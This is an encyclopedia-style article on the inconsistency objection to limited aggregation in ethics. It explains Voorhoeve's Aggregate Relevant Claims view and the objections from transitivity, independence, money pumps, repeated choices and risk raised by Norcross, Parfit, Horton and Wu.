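# The inconsistency objection to limited aggregation in ethics

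## What is limited aggregation, and in what sense might it be inconsistent?

Limited aggregation, which some authors call partial aggregation, is a position in moral philosophy about whom to help when you cannot help everyone. Its defenders hold that many people's smaller harms can together outweigh one person's greater harm, but only when the smaller harms are close enough to the greater one in size. Critics have objected for more than twenty years that the position is inconsistent. They argue that its verdicts look plausible individually but conflict when we chain them together, repeat them, spread the harms out as risks, or merge several choices into one.

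Limited aggregation starts from two cases, which Tomlin (2017) states most simply in *On limited aggregation*. In the first, you can save one person from death or some larger number of people from paralysis. In the second, you can save one person from death or some larger number from a mild headache. In each case, is there a number large enough that you should help the many and let the one die?

Philosophers usually discuss such cases in terms of claims. A person's claim to your help is stronger the more she would gain from it and the worse off she would be without it.

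A believer in full aggregation answers yes to both questions, because they add up the strengths of the claims on each side. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a claim against death has strength 1,000, a claim against paralysis 400 and a claim against a headache 0.001. Three claims against paralysis then outweigh the claim against death, and so do a million and one claims against headaches. If the headache's number were smaller, more headaches would be needed, but enough of them would still outweigh the death, since some multiple of any positive number exceeds 1,000. Utilitarians reason this way, and so do most people who give extra weight to the badly off. As Voorhoeve (2015) points out in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, a finite extra weight merely raises the number of headaches needed.

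Anti-aggregationists answer no to both questions, because they think we should satisfy the strongest individual claim, however many weaker claims oppose it. Limited aggregationists answer yes for paralysis and no for headaches.

Public bodies have faced the second case in practice. In 1990 a commission in Oregon ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public health programme for the poor, by their cost per unit of health gained. It placed tooth capping above treatment for terminal appendicitis. The outcry helped make Oregon drop the ranking (Voorhoeve 2018, *Balancing small against large burdens*).

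### How the relevance view works

A limited aggregationist has to explain why numbers matter in one case and not in the other. T. M. Scanlon suggested in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that a lesser harm may still be serious enough to be "relevant" to a greater one. If it is, you should take into account the number of people on each side; otherwise, you should prevent the greater harm regardless of the numbers. Frances Kamm had already defended a similar idea, the Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, on which some gains and losses are too small to count in a decision when other people have much more at stake.

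Tomlin's name for this family is the Relevance View. It is the main form of limited aggregation, though there are others: Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, propose a version built on a threshold. The most discussed relevance view is Aggregate Relevant Claims, or ARC, which the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, introduced. It has five clauses:

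1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to your help.
2. Claims compete when you cannot satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more your help would raise the person's well-being, and the lower the level from which it would do so.
4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough in comparison with the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. You should add up the strengths of the relevant claims that each option would satisfy, and choose an option with the largest total.

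In the paralysis case, the strongest competing claim is the claim against death, at 1,000. If a paralysis claim of 400 is close enough to 1,000 to pass clause 4, every claim against paralysis goes into the sum. Three of them total 1,200, so you should save the three. In the headache case, each claim is 0.001, which is too far below 1,000 to pass clause 4. The total under clause 5 is therefore zero whether there are ten headaches or ten trillion, and you should save the life.

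The relevance test comes before the addition and compares claims one to one, so a claim that fails it doesn't count, however many people have the same claim. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, describes this as the difference between outweighing a reason and disabling it. An outweighed reason keeps its weight, so more reasons of the same kind could change the outcome, whereas a disabled reason has no weight in that choice. It may well have weight in another choice. For example, a claim to be spared a headache plausibly counts when the alternative is saving someone's finger. Relevance is therefore a relation between claims, and whether the same headache counts can depend on what else you could do.

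Voorhoeve states ARC for simple choices, in which the outcomes are certain and the claims on a given side are either all relevant or all irrelevant. The two opening cases are simpler still, since each involves two groups and everyone within a group has the same claim.

### Why draw the line there?

Voorhoeve's rationale for ARC draws on two ways of treating people as equals. The first adds up people's claims, counting equally strong claims equally, so that satisfying a hundred of them is a hundred times as important as satisfying one. The second takes seriously that people live separate lives. It compares each person's claim with each rival claim, one pair at a time, and always gives priority to the stronger. Voorhoeve thinks both have some authority, and ARC is a compromise between them. It tells you to satisfy the greatest sum of claims, provided that you do not depart too far from the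 one-to-one comparisons.

Voorhoeve offers a test for whether a weaker claim is relevant to the strongest competing one. Suppose the person with the weaker claim cares about herself as much as morality permits and about strangers as little as it requires. If she would then put her own claim first, an onlooker can sympathize with her wish to press it, in a sense Voorhoeve borrows from Adam Smith, and her claim is relevant. For example, someone who could spend her money either on preventing her own paralysis or on saving a stranger's life would be admirable if she saved the stranger, but she has no duty to, so paralysis is relevant to death. A headache is not relevant to death, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid one, and even the headache sufferers, if they are decent, agree that the life comes first.

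John Halstead has complained that this is ad hoc, a set of adjustments that happens to preserve the two verdicts. Voorhoeve replies that confident judgments about cases support a principle that explains them, and that the principle in turn supports the judgments. Most moral theory seems to proceed this way. It also means that the rationale cannot provide much support if its own implications look wrong.

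In *Partial Aggregation*, Kneer and Viehoff asked 138 people whether a hospital should treat very many severed fingers or save one head-trauma patient per quarter. About 66% said that no number of fingers could outweigh the life. Participants were also asked how much they would have to sacrifice to save a stranger from a burning building. Roughly 41% of those who had refused to aggregate put the limit below the loss of a finger. By Voorhoeve's test, if you may keep your finger rather than save a stranger's life, the loss of a finger is relevant to a life, and enough lost fingers should outweigh it. These respondents accept that you may keep the finger but deny that any number of fingers could outweigh a life. Kneer and Viehoff do not treat this as a refutation, since Voorhoeve's argument concerns the correct view of self-sacrifice, not the popular one. But Kamm and Victor Tadros make the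 same pair of judgments, and Tadros prefers to take it as a basic moral fact that much stronger claims cancel weaker ones. A relevance view can therefore do without Voorhoeve's rationale, but it then explains less.

### Better outcomes and right choices

Scanlon, Kamm and Voorhoeve all defend limited aggregation in the normative form discussed so far, which concerns whom you ought to save. Larry Temkin, in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), defends an evaluative form, which concerns how good or bad outcomes are. He holds that fifty people with quadriplegia would be a worse outcome than virtually any number of people with a slight cold.

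Limited aggregation about which outcomes are better is a different view from limited aggregation about what we ought to do. You might think that curing a billion headaches would do more good in total than saving a life, and still think it wrong to let the person die. Or you might accept Temkin's view of outcomes and be a consequentialist, who holds that we must always bring about the best available outcome. The charge of inconsistency is also more serious for the view about outcomes. Tomlin regards it as a serious matter to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. He finds it much less troubling to deny the same of "ought to be chosen over".

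### How many people share the two judgments?

Much of the case for limited aggregation depends on the claim that the two verdicts are common sense. Voorhoeve (2015) reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a European philosophy mailing list. Respondents judged whether, for each condition, there is a number of people one should cure rather than save a young adult's life.

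| Enough cases of paraplegia? | Enough headaches? | Matching position | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Limited aggregation | 63.9% |
| No | No | Anti-aggregation | 31.2% |
| Yes | Yes | Full aggregation | 4.1% |
| No | Yes | None of the three | 0.8% |

As Voorhoeve concedes, people already interested in aggregation probably answered in disproportionate numbers.

Earlier studies give lower figures. Voorhoeve reviewed four of them in 2018. From a 1996 study of 42 university students, Voorhoeve inferred that 35.7% thought curing some number of painful brain-lining tumours, but no number of minor cysts, would match saving ten lives. That study asked how many cures would bring an equal benefit, which is Temkin's question rather than Scanlon's. In a 2007 study of a representative US sample of 827 people, the comparable share was 19.5%. Voorhoeve treats this as a lower bound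 because the smaller harm, paralysis of a foot, was not trivial. A third study, about income, found a share of 33.0% among 642 British and Norwegian students. The fourth reported only median answers, so the share cannot be calculated from it.

Kneer and Viehoff later asked American participants about six pairings of four medical conditions, and analysed the responses of 77. Some 58% refused to aggregate in some pairings but not in all, 39% refused in every pairing, and 3% in none. Almost everyone in the sample (94%) accepted the "no" half of the pair, saying that no number of cysts could outweigh ten deaths from appendicitis. But 68% said the same of the brain-lining tumour, which causes constant and often severe pain, and so rejected the "yes" half.

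This pair of judgments is common, though the share of people who make it ranges from a fifth to nearly two thirds, depending on the sample, the harms and the wording. Its popularity does not make it reliable, since people may be unable to feel how much a trillion headaches amount to. Voorhoeve takes this suspicion seriously but argues that it would explain the "no" verdict only if the felt importance of headaches approached a ceiling as their number grew. Research on the untrained number sense points instead to a logarithmic scale, which grows ever more slowly but has no ceiling.

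*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* develops the suspicion into a dilemma about a few minutes' delay for each of a googol theatregoers, with nothing else at stake. If the delay matters enormously, our intuitions about its importance are wrong, and we should not trust our intuition that the show should stop for a collapsed stagehand. If it matters little, then harms and benefits to separate people never add up, and full anti-aggregation follows. The argument has some force against Temkin's form of the view. A defender of the normative form can reply that relevance concerns what to do when claims conflict, and does not imply any theory of how much the delay matters in isolation.

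### From two verdicts to a contradiction

Tomlin calls the two answers "prima facie inconsistent", and Mann calls them "apparently conflicting". The qualifiers matter because one answer concerns death and paralysis and the other concerns death and headaches, so someone who accepts both does not assert and deny the same thing.

The ceiling hypothesis shows that the two verdicts can be true together. Suppose preventing a death counts for 1,000. As the number of people affected grows, the importance of preventing headaches approaches 900 without ever reaching it, and the importance of preventing paralysis approaches 5,000. This single scale ranks every option, and on it enough cases of paralysis outweigh a death but no number of headaches does. The scale may well seem objectionable because it gives the millionth sufferer less weight than the first, and ARC does not use it, since ARC counts every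 further relevant claim in full. But that objection is a moral one, and the two verdicts are consistent as long as such a scale is possible. Mann (2026), in *The Relevance View*, goes further and holds that relevance makes the two verdicts coherent.

A critic therefore needs further verdicts, about harms of intermediate size or about larger and more mixed groups. These verdicts do not contradict one another by themselves either, so long as each concerns a different choice. Someone can, for example, pick tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea. Her choices are inconsistent only if we add a premise, such as that anyone who picks tea over coffee and coffee over water must also pick tea over water. The critic also needs a premise of this kind, called a bridging principle, which links verdicts on separate choices. Without it, the verdicts do not contradict one another.

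In every version of the inconsistency objection, the critic shows that certain verdicts and a bridging principle cannot all be true. Logic does not settle which of them to give up. The objection succeeds only if the principle is more credible than the verdicts it conflicts with, and if a limited aggregationist has to accept those verdicts.

The oldest versions of the objection use principles that link verdicts about different pairs of options. One is transitivity, on which A is better than C if A is better than B and B is better than C. A parallel condition applies to "ought to be chosen over". Another is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, on which adding a third option should not change which of the first two ought to be chosen over the other. Alastair Norcross and Halstead rely on such principles.

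Another group of principles covers repeated choices and choices made under risk. Derek Parfit asked what happens when people face the same kind of choice repeatedly, and Joe Horton added risk. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, argues that Horton's argument does not need the risk, and that limited aggregation really conflicts with principles about how choices made at different times should fit together.

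The remaining principles concern what should happen to a verdict when we add further claims to both sides or merge two separate choices into one. Tomlin and Horton construct cases of the first kind, and Hart (2024) answers Horton's in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. Kacper Kowalczyk, who offers a puzzle about merged choices, cautions that many puzzles in the earlier literature mainly target people who refuse to aggregate at all, and that using them against people who refuse only sometimes requires a separate argument.

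## Can its verdicts on pairs of options be fitted together?

Alastair Norcross raised an early version of the objection against consequentialists. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) imagines a vast number of people with mild headaches that will last another hour unless somebody kills an innocent person. Someone who believes in a moral restriction on killing can refuse to kill even if she thinks the headaches are the worse outcome. A consequentialist has no such restriction, so to avoid concluding that enough headaches would justify the killing, she has to claim that any number of mild headaches is less bad than one premature death. Norcross calls this claim Less. It is the evaluative form of the "no" half of limited aggregation.

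She might say instead that the death and the headaches are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. Norcross thinks this doesn't give her the result she wants, which is that killing is wrong and refusing to kill is right. If an act is permissible only when it is at least as good as every alternative, both are wrong. If an act is permissible whenever no alternative is better, both are permissible.

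### The chain from death to headaches

Norcross's argument against Less begins with a much stronger claim, that anything worse than a mild headache is worse than any number of mild headaches. On that claim, one mildly sprained ankle would be worse than billions of headaches, which Norcross calls "wildly implausible". So there are misfortunes that are worse than a headache but that enough headaches can outweigh. The same seems true further up the scale. Enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up to some mutilation that is worse than a death if enough people suffer it. Norcross then arranges these judgments in a chain:

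1. Some number of mutilations is worse than one death.
2. Some number of a lesser misfortune is worse than that number of mutilations.
3. Further steps of the same kind lead down to broken ankles, and some number of mild sprains is worse than that number of broken ankles.
4. Some number of mild headaches is worse than that number of sprains.

If "worse than" is transitive, the headaches at the bottom are worse than the death at the top, and Less is false.

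Schönherr (2017), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, illustrates how the numbers build up. It is worse for ten people to have a serious migraine six days a week than for one person to have one every day, and worse still for a hundred people to have one five days a week. By transitivity, the hundred people's migraines are worse than the one person's. Thirty such tenfold steps would take us to a million trillion trillion people, so it isn't surprising that the end of the chain looks so unlike its beginning.

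The chain has to reach the headaches. John Broome pointed out that even if every harm can be outweighed by some lesser harm, a chain of ever smaller harms could go on forever while approaching a level it never passes. Schönherr accepts the point but thinks it is only a minor formal problem, because we can write out a finite chain from a premature death to a barely noticeable one-minute headache.

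### Denying a link

Anyone who keeps both Less and transitivity must reject one of the steps. The first is the obvious candidate, since many people say that no amount of anything else is worth as much as a life. Norcross doubts that anyone who thinks about it will believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. He finds rejecting a later step even less plausible.

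Dale Dorsey put the break at harms that interfere with a person's major life projects, holding that any such harm is worse than any number of harms that leave everyone's projects intact. Schönherr replies with the case of Bob, who wants to be a trombonist. If Ann presses a red button, the noise of the trombone will give Bob terrible headaches and he will take up the flute, his second choice. If she presses a green button, everyone will get headaches almost bad enough to upset their plans. Schönherr finds it overwhelmingly plausible that she should press the red one. Dorsey could instead count only harms that rule out every life project, but then one person's loss of all her projects would be worse than billions of people's loss of nearly all of theirs. Schönherr argues that Dorsey cannot blame vague boundaries either, because a million people could have serious migraines for a month without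 even a borderline case of interference with anyone's life plans.

The ceiling hypothesis shows that the chain can break without setting one kind of harm above the next, contrary to what these replies assume. It is plausible that enough headaches outweigh one sprain, but the chain requires enough headaches to outweigh the enormous number of sprains carried over from the previous step. Suppose that a death counts for 1,000 and one sprain for 2, and that as the numbers grow, the combined importance of sprains approaches 1,200 and that of headaches approaches 900. Enough headaches then outweigh one sprain, or a hundred, and enough sprains outweigh a death. But no number of headaches outweighs sprains whose combined importance has passed 900. This result is consistent with both Less and transitivity. The drawback is that the millionth person's sprain matters far less than the first person's.

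A defender of ARC, Voorhoeve's relevance view, can't deny a link in this way, since ARC gives every relevant claim its full weight. She can't easily deny one in another way either, because each harm in a finely graded chain is close enough to the next to be relevant to it, even though the first and last are very far apart. She therefore accepts every step, but also that no number of headaches outweighs a death, so she has to resist the inference from the steps to the conclusion.

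### Giving up transitivity

For a view about which outcomes are better, resisting the inference means denying that "better than" is transitive. Norcross illustrates the consequences with a runaway trolley that has three cars. If the driver does nothing, one car will go down each of three tracks. The driver can instead send all three cars down the left track, killing one person, down the middle track, breaking a million people's legs, or down the right track, giving ten billion people mild headaches. Suppose the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Doing nothing is worst because all three harms would occur. But each of the other three options is worse than one of the others, so a driver who must never choose a worse option over a better one has no permissible choice.

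Larry Temkin is willing to doubt transitivity. Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, explains Temkin's reasoning that how good an outcome is can depend on what we compare it with, so a series of comparisons can fail to be transitive. Voorhoeve grants that there may be some dependence of this kind. But if every available option is worse than another, our notion of what is better can no longer guide our choices. Voorhoeve thinks transitivity has force because we need to avoid such cases.

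Norcross considers an argument that might support Temkin. Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, who receives $10,000 each time he turns the current up by one. He can't feel any single increase, so each looks like an improvement. At the top he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would give it all back to return to zero. Norcross replies that some of the increases must make a real difference, even if the man can't detect it by introspection. He screams at 1,000 but not at 0, so at least one step must change his behaviour. We therefore need not accept that he is better off after every step.

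Norcross also thinks that Less is more doubtful than it looks, because it is sometimes better to raise a speed limit for the convenience of many drivers, even though a few people will die as a result. (He published a separate argument from risk in 1998.) Transitivity, by contrast, is "deeply entrenched", and some philosophers may regard it as true by definition. Norcross seems to have the stronger case, since Less rests on an intuition about numbers too large to imagine, and a consequentialist who gives up transitivity to keep Less may be left with no permissible choice.

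### The same charge about whom to help

Scanlon, Kamm and Voorhoeve can accept all of this, including that the headaches are the worse outcome, because their views concern whom we ought to help. In "Contractualism and Aggregation" (2002), Norcross extended the charge to contractualists such as Scanlon, who judge acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Derek Parfit made the same charge in 2003, as did John Halstead in "The Numbers Always Count" (2016). Voorhoeve reports that all three use a choice among three groups to argue that ARC violates principles of rational choice, including transitivity.

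Norcross's trolley numbers can also be used in a rescue case. Suppose you can save one person's life, prevent a million broken legs or prevent ten billion mild headaches. As before, the made-up strengths are 1,000 for a claim against death and 0.001 for a claim against a headache, and a claim against a broken leg now has a strength of 5. A claim is relevant if it is at least one ten-thousandth as strong as the strongest claim competing with it. A broken leg is then relevant to a death, and a headache to a broken leg, but a headache is not relevant to a death. The table gives the total strength of the relevant claims that each rescue would satisfy.

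| Rescues available | Life | Legs | Headaches | ARC's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life or legs | 1,000 | 5,000,000 | – | Legs |
| Legs or headaches | – | 5,000,000 | 10,000,000 | Headaches |
| Life or headaches | 1,000 | – | 0 | Life |
| All three | 1,000 | 5,000,000 | 0 | Legs |

The first three rows form a circle. The fourth avoids Norcross's dead end, since ARC does pick an option when all three rescues are possible. But the second and fourth rows together breach the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under ARC, you should prevent the broken legs when all three rescues are available, but if the dying person then moves out of reach, you should prevent the headaches instead, even though you were never going to save him. This also breaches basic contraction consistency, the related principle that an option that is right to choose from a larger set is still right to choose from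 any smaller set that contains it.

Mann (2026) develops new versions of the relevance view that avoid what Mann sees as ARC's shortcomings and extend the view beyond simple cases. But no version can keep the first three rows and satisfy independence unless it forbids all three rescues. If it permits saving the life, it conflicts with the first row, where you should prevent the broken legs. If it permits preventing the broken legs, it conflicts with the second row, and if it permits preventing the headaches, it conflicts with the third. Someone who holds these three verdicts must therefore either accept dead ends or accept that an option you won't take can affect which of the others you should choose.

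### Respect for the person who will die anyway

The critics make this dependence look strange in two ways. First, suppose you can prevent either the broken legs or the headaches, and you don't know whether you could save the dying person instead. Under ARC you should try to find out, because the answer determines which group you should help. But you already know that you won't save him either way. Second, if the reason for ignoring the headaches is respect for the dying person, it is hard to see how that respect could require you to prevent other people's broken legs while he dies.

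Kamm answers, and Voorhoeve agrees, that preventing the headaches would disrespect the dying person, because it would fail to honour how much more he has at stake than anyone else. Tadros, as Hart summarises him, thinks instead that a much weaker claim cannot ground a duty when someone has a claim against death. Either account explains how the dying person's claim can rule out preventing the headaches even when saving him is not the right choice.

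Voorhoeve argues that common-sense morality already contains this pattern, and gives an example of a kind that Kamm first analysed. You have a spare room and could take in an asylum seeker. That would be generous but isn't your duty, and you prefer to live alone. Then a friend asks to stay, and you once promised to put him up. You may not break the promise just to keep your privacy, but you may break it to house the asylum seeker. Since you must now give up your privacy anyway, you take in the asylum seeker. Your friend's request changes what you may do, even though you turn it down. If you can't remember whether he asked, you should look for his email, even though you know you would refuse.

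The example shows that breaching independence need not be irrational, but it is a weaker defence of ARC's breach. In the spare-room case, a promise you made takes an option away from you. In the rescue case, ten billion people with claims of their own go without help because of someone who dies regardless. They could fairly point out that you would have helped them if he had been beyond saving. ARC's defender must reply that you owe it to him not to put headaches ahead of his life, even when he gains nothing from it. That is hard to believe unless one already thinks the headaches shouldn't count.

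Halstead raises a similar worry about Voorhoeve's sympathy test. He argues that we fail to sympathize with the headache sufferers only if we compare one headache with one death, and that we should compare claims in that way only if the non-aggregative approach is right. Voorhoeve replies that the test is not meant to justify that approach. He assumes that the approach has some merit and uses the test to explain which departures from it are especially serious.

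### Describing the options more finely

Voorhoeve also uses an idea from Broome to deny that ARC's choices are intransitive. Before we can tell whether someone's choices are consistent, we have to describe her options by everything she counts as a reason for choosing. For a defender of ARC, this includes whether the claims are relevant, so preventing headaches when they are relevant is a different option from preventing them when they are not. A single ranking then covers every row of the table, in which relevant headaches come first, then legs, then the life, then irrelevant headaches. This removes the circle. It also removes the breach of independence, because the choice among three rescues and the choice between two no longer have the headache option in common.

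Temkin objects that transitivity then "fails to apply", and that we lose the convenience of finding the best option by comparing two at a time. Voorhoeve replies that it makes sense to rank relevant headaches above irrelevant ones, even though no choice could ever include both, and that pairwise comparison still works. Suppose a chain of rescues starts with saving a life, and only the claims in the first nine are relevant when the life is at stake. The ninth rescue beats the eighth, the eighth beats the seventh, and so on down to the first, which beats everything from the tenth onwards, so the ninth is best.

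Describing the options more finely removes an inconsistency only if the added detail is a good reason for choosing differently. Otherwise, someone who picks tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea could escape criticism by treating tea as a different drink whenever water is on offer.

Tomlin points out that utilitarians rely on such details too. Suppose you must give some good to one of three candidates. Suppose also, with made-up numbers, that other people's happiness would be 10 if A gets it, 9 if B does and 8 if C does, but that C would lose 5 from the misery of being passed over for A specifically. When there are only two candidates, a utilitarian should choose A over B (10 to 9), B over C (9 to 8) and C over A (8 to 5). With all three she should choose B, and if C drops out she should switch to A. ARC's verdicts follow the same pattern. The utilitarian will rightly say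 that choosing A and upsetting C is a different option from choosing A when C isn't there. Tomlin concludes that the dispute is about what matters morally, and that "ought to be chosen over" isn't a relation we should expect to be transitive.

Even Tomlin, a critic of the relevance view, finds its defenders' replies to these charges convincing. But while everyone agrees that C's misery matters, the critics dispute whether it matters that a much stronger claim was available to satisfy when nobody is going to satisfy it.

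### Paying to go round in a circle

A money pump is a series of trades that each look acceptable to a person with circular rankings but together leave her worse off. For example, a rescuer is about to save the life, and a dealer who controls her equipment charges $10 for each change of plan. She pays to switch to the legs, then to the headaches, then back to the life, and ends up with her original plan and $30 less.

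A rescuer who can foresee the offers will avoid this. She knows that if she switches to preventing the headaches, she will then pay to switch to saving the life. The second offer is therefore a choice between preventing the broken legs and saving the life. She prefers to prevent the broken legs, so she pays $10 once and stops. A follower of ARC would stop there for a simpler reason, which is that all three rescues are available to her and ARC picks preventing the broken legs from among them.

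But foresight doesn't help if the offers come in a different order. Suppose the rescuer can pay $10 now to prevent the broken legs, or wait. If she waits, she can save the life or wait again. If she waits twice, the life is lost and she can prevent either the headaches or the broken legs for free. She foresees that at the last stage she would prevent the headaches rather than the broken legs. At the second stage, waiting would therefore lead to preventing the headaches, so she would save the life instead. This means that her choice at the first stage is between preventing the broken legs for $10 and saving the life, and she pays. She could have prevented the same broken legs for nothing by waiting twice. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book on the subject, finds money-pump arguments for transitivity compelling as arguments about rational preference.

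A defender of ARC can respond that the rescuer should make a plan at the start, wait twice and then prevent the broken legs as she intended. Respect for the dying person might even support this, since she would be treating his death lightly if she passed up the chance to save him and then relieved headaches. But the relevance of a claim would then depend on the past as well as on the options still open. Two rescuers could face the same choice between broken legs and headaches yet have different duties, because one of them had the chance to save a life an hour earlier.

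## What happens when such choices are repeated or made under risk?

Derek Parfit's objection needs just one kind of choice, made many times, whereas the circular verdicts on lives, legs and headaches appear only when we compare choices between different kinds of harm. In *Justifiability to each person*, Parfit (2003) considers the claim that we ought to give one person another year of life rather than give any number of others one more minute each. His main target is Scanlon's rule that people may object to a principle only because of what it would mean for a single individual. But a limited aggregationist will probably accept the claim too, since a minute seems far too small to be relevant to a year.

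In a community of 1,000,001 people, each person has one turn as the one who could get the year. If we give the year every time, everyone gains 525,600 minutes. If we give the minutes every time, everyone gains one minute on each of the other million turns, or 1,000,000 minutes in total. Always giving the year therefore leaves each person 474,400 minutes, or about 329 days, worse off. Parfit gives the same example with a year of pain and a minute of pain, and concludes that both claims are false.

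A limited aggregationist could concede that a minute counts against a year, but if she still thinks that a second doesn't, the critic can raise the same objection using a bigger community. If the smaller benefit is 1/*m* of the larger one, always choosing the larger leaves everyone worse off in any community of more than *m* + 1 people.

Anti-aggregationists face this problem with far fewer people. Suppose there are four people and four choices, each between giving a different person a year and giving the other three nine months each. An anti-aggregationist chooses the year every time, so everyone ends up with twelve months when they could have had twenty-seven. A limited aggregationist avoids this, because nine months is surely close enough to a year to count. This contrast supports the caution about such puzzles in Kowalczyk (2024), *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*.

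### From the series to the single act

It is hard to dispute that the whole series is a mistake, but less clear what follows about a single act. A wrong series need not consist of wrong acts. For example, taking fifty painkillers in fifty minutes could kill you, but there is nothing wrong with taking one. So even if the series is wrong and the acts are all alike, a critic can't conclude from this alone that each act is wrong, or that it would be wrong even if nobody repeated it.

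The critic can answer that the pills interact, whereas Parfit's acts are independent. The effect of the thirtieth pill depends on the twenty-nine you have already taken, but a year is worth as much to Ann, and everyone else loses the same minute, whether or not Bob gets a year tomorrow. This seems right about the effects. But a limited aggregationist doesn't think that the rightness of an act depends only on its effects. She also asks how much each person has at stake in a choice compared with the others, and the answer changes with what we count as one choice, because someone who loses a minute in each act loses a million minutes in the series.

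Johan Gustafsson's "Sequential Dominance and the Anti-Aggregation Principle" (2015) doesn't infer that an act is wrong from the wrongness of the series it belongs to. Gustafsson assumes that you do something wrong if you knowingly carry out a sequence of acts that is worse for everybody than another sequence you could have carried out. Anyone who always puts the much greater harm first will break this rule in a case like Parfit's. The pills case isn't a counterexample to the rule, because the rule doesn't specify which act in the sequence was wrong. But it does imply that someone who did her duty each time has still done something wrong. Gustafsson aims the argument at anti-aggregation, but it uses only the verdict that limited aggregationists share.

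Defenders of limited aggregation can satisfy Gustafsson's rule by treating a series of choices known in advance as one choice between two policies. Everyone does better under the policy of giving minutes, so nobody has a claim against it. No stronger claim then makes the claims to minutes irrelevant, so ARC recommends giving the minutes.

This defence gives a different answer when the series is shorter. Suppose that a claim counts only if it is at least a hundredth as strong as the strongest claim against it, and that strength is proportional to the minutes at stake. If only 5,000 people will get a turn, each of the others loses 5,000 minutes under the policy of giving years, while each of the 5,000 loses about 520,600 under the policy of giving minutes. The smaller loss is just under a hundredth of the larger, so the claims of the others don't count and we should give the years. If 6,000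 people will get a turn, the smaller loss is more than a hundredth of the larger, and since nearly a million people face it, we should give the minutes. What we owe the first person therefore depends on whether we will face 5,000 such choices or 6,000.

### Small risks for small benefits

A critic can use risk to make a similar argument without the long chain from death down to headaches. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, compares three outcomes: one person dies, five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, or five million people each have a moderate headache for a day. Norcross thinks the single death is better than the risks, which can be expected to kill five people and have less than a 1% chance of killing nobody. He thinks the risks are better than the headaches, since it makes sense to drive to the pharmacy for a painkiller even at that risk.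 If "better than" is transitive, one death is better than five million headaches.

Norcross had used a similar example, about speed limits, a year earlier. Few people think the United States is obliged to impose a national limit of 50 miles per hour, though it would very probably save many lives each year and sacrifice only convenience. Norcross argues that it doesn't matter that nobody can identify the victims, since a governor who bombs a ruined city to kill its last few survivors is not excused by never learning who they were. Nor is it enough that road users share in the benefit and accept the danger, because faster traffic also kills children, pedestrians and people who breathe the exhaust. These are good answers, but a limited aggregationist can still doubt that only convenience is at stake, because slower freight raises prices and may cause some people to lose their livelihoods.

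Norcross's 1998 argument is about which outcomes are better, so someone who holds only the normative form of limited aggregation can ignore it. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, reworks it as an argument about what you may do. A victim has swallowed a poison that causes a headache and then death. One antidote is certain to save her life but leaves the headache. Another cures the headache too, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. It seems that you may bring her the second, just as you may drive a friend to the airport to spare her the subway. If so, you may do the same for a different victim each day. After twenty billion victims, the chance that nobody has died is about two in a billion, and the likely result is some twenty deaths and billions of cured headaches. Dougherty argues that if you may make such a result practically certain, you may also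 bring it about directly, which implies that you may let someone die to cure enough headaches.

Parfit wrote in 1984 that we should not ignore a tiny chance when we will take it a very large number of times. This principle would stop the argument at the second step, but Dougherty thinks it rests on a misunderstanding of independent risks. If you wonder whether you left the gas on, only today's risk and today's inconvenience matter, however often you have failed to go back and check. Dougherty doesn't say which of the two intuitions we should give up, and admits to finding no satisfactory way to reconcile them.

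Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, concludes that no partially aggregative view is adequate and that we should aggregate fully. In Wu's slightly simplified version of Horton's example, you walk down a corridor past a zillion buttons. Each button cures the headache of someone on your left and gives someone on your right one ticket in a lottery with a zillion tickets, whose winner will be killed. Pressing any one button seems right, since we run similar risks whenever we drive to get somebody an aspirin. But if you press them all, you cure a zillion headaches and somebody is certain to die, and limited aggregationists think you must not make that trade.

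### One day at a time, or all at once

Wu's own version of the case leaves out the risk. Suppose that 20 arms outweigh one life and 20 fingers outweigh one arm, but that no number of fingers outweighs a life. You will face three choices about different groups of people:

| Day | First rescue | Second rescue | Limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms | Second |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers | Second |
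| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life | Second |

If you decide each day separately, you save one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, as in the second column. Choosing the first column every day would have saved exactly twice as many of each. This is a problem for limited aggregation in particular, because neither an anti-aggregationist nor a full aggregationist would choose the second column on all three days. An anti-aggregationist would save the two lives on Monday and the 80 arms on Tuesday, and a full aggregationist would save the fingers on Wednesday.

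Wu defends limited aggregation by distinguishing two ways of judging a series of choices. On the Immediate Perspective, you look only at what your present choice affects. The people in Wednesday's rescues give you no reason to do anything on Monday, because nothing you do on Monday will affect them. On the Planning Perspective, you compare whole sequences and choose the one with the best result. The objection works only if both perspectives govern the same case, and Wu thinks we have no reason to expect this. In ordinary cases the two perspectives agree, so we can't tell from our intuitions which one we are relying on.

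Other common judgments have the same structure. Plausibly, you should endure one more second of great pain to spare a hundred strangers an hour of it each, however long you have already suffered. But you needn't endure decades of such pain to spare any number of strangers an hour each. Anyone who accepts both judgments has to reject some of the principles that link single choices to a series of them.

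Horton objects to each perspective. On the first, you must save the 40 arms on Monday, but if you could carry out all three of the better rescues at once, you should do that instead. It seems absurd that you aren't allowed to reach the same result over three days. On the second, you should save the two lives on Monday if you will live until Wednesday, but the 40 arms if you will die of a weak heart that night. Wu answers that each objection relies on the other perspective. That is true, but limited aggregationists, unlike full aggregationists, still have to accept one of these results.

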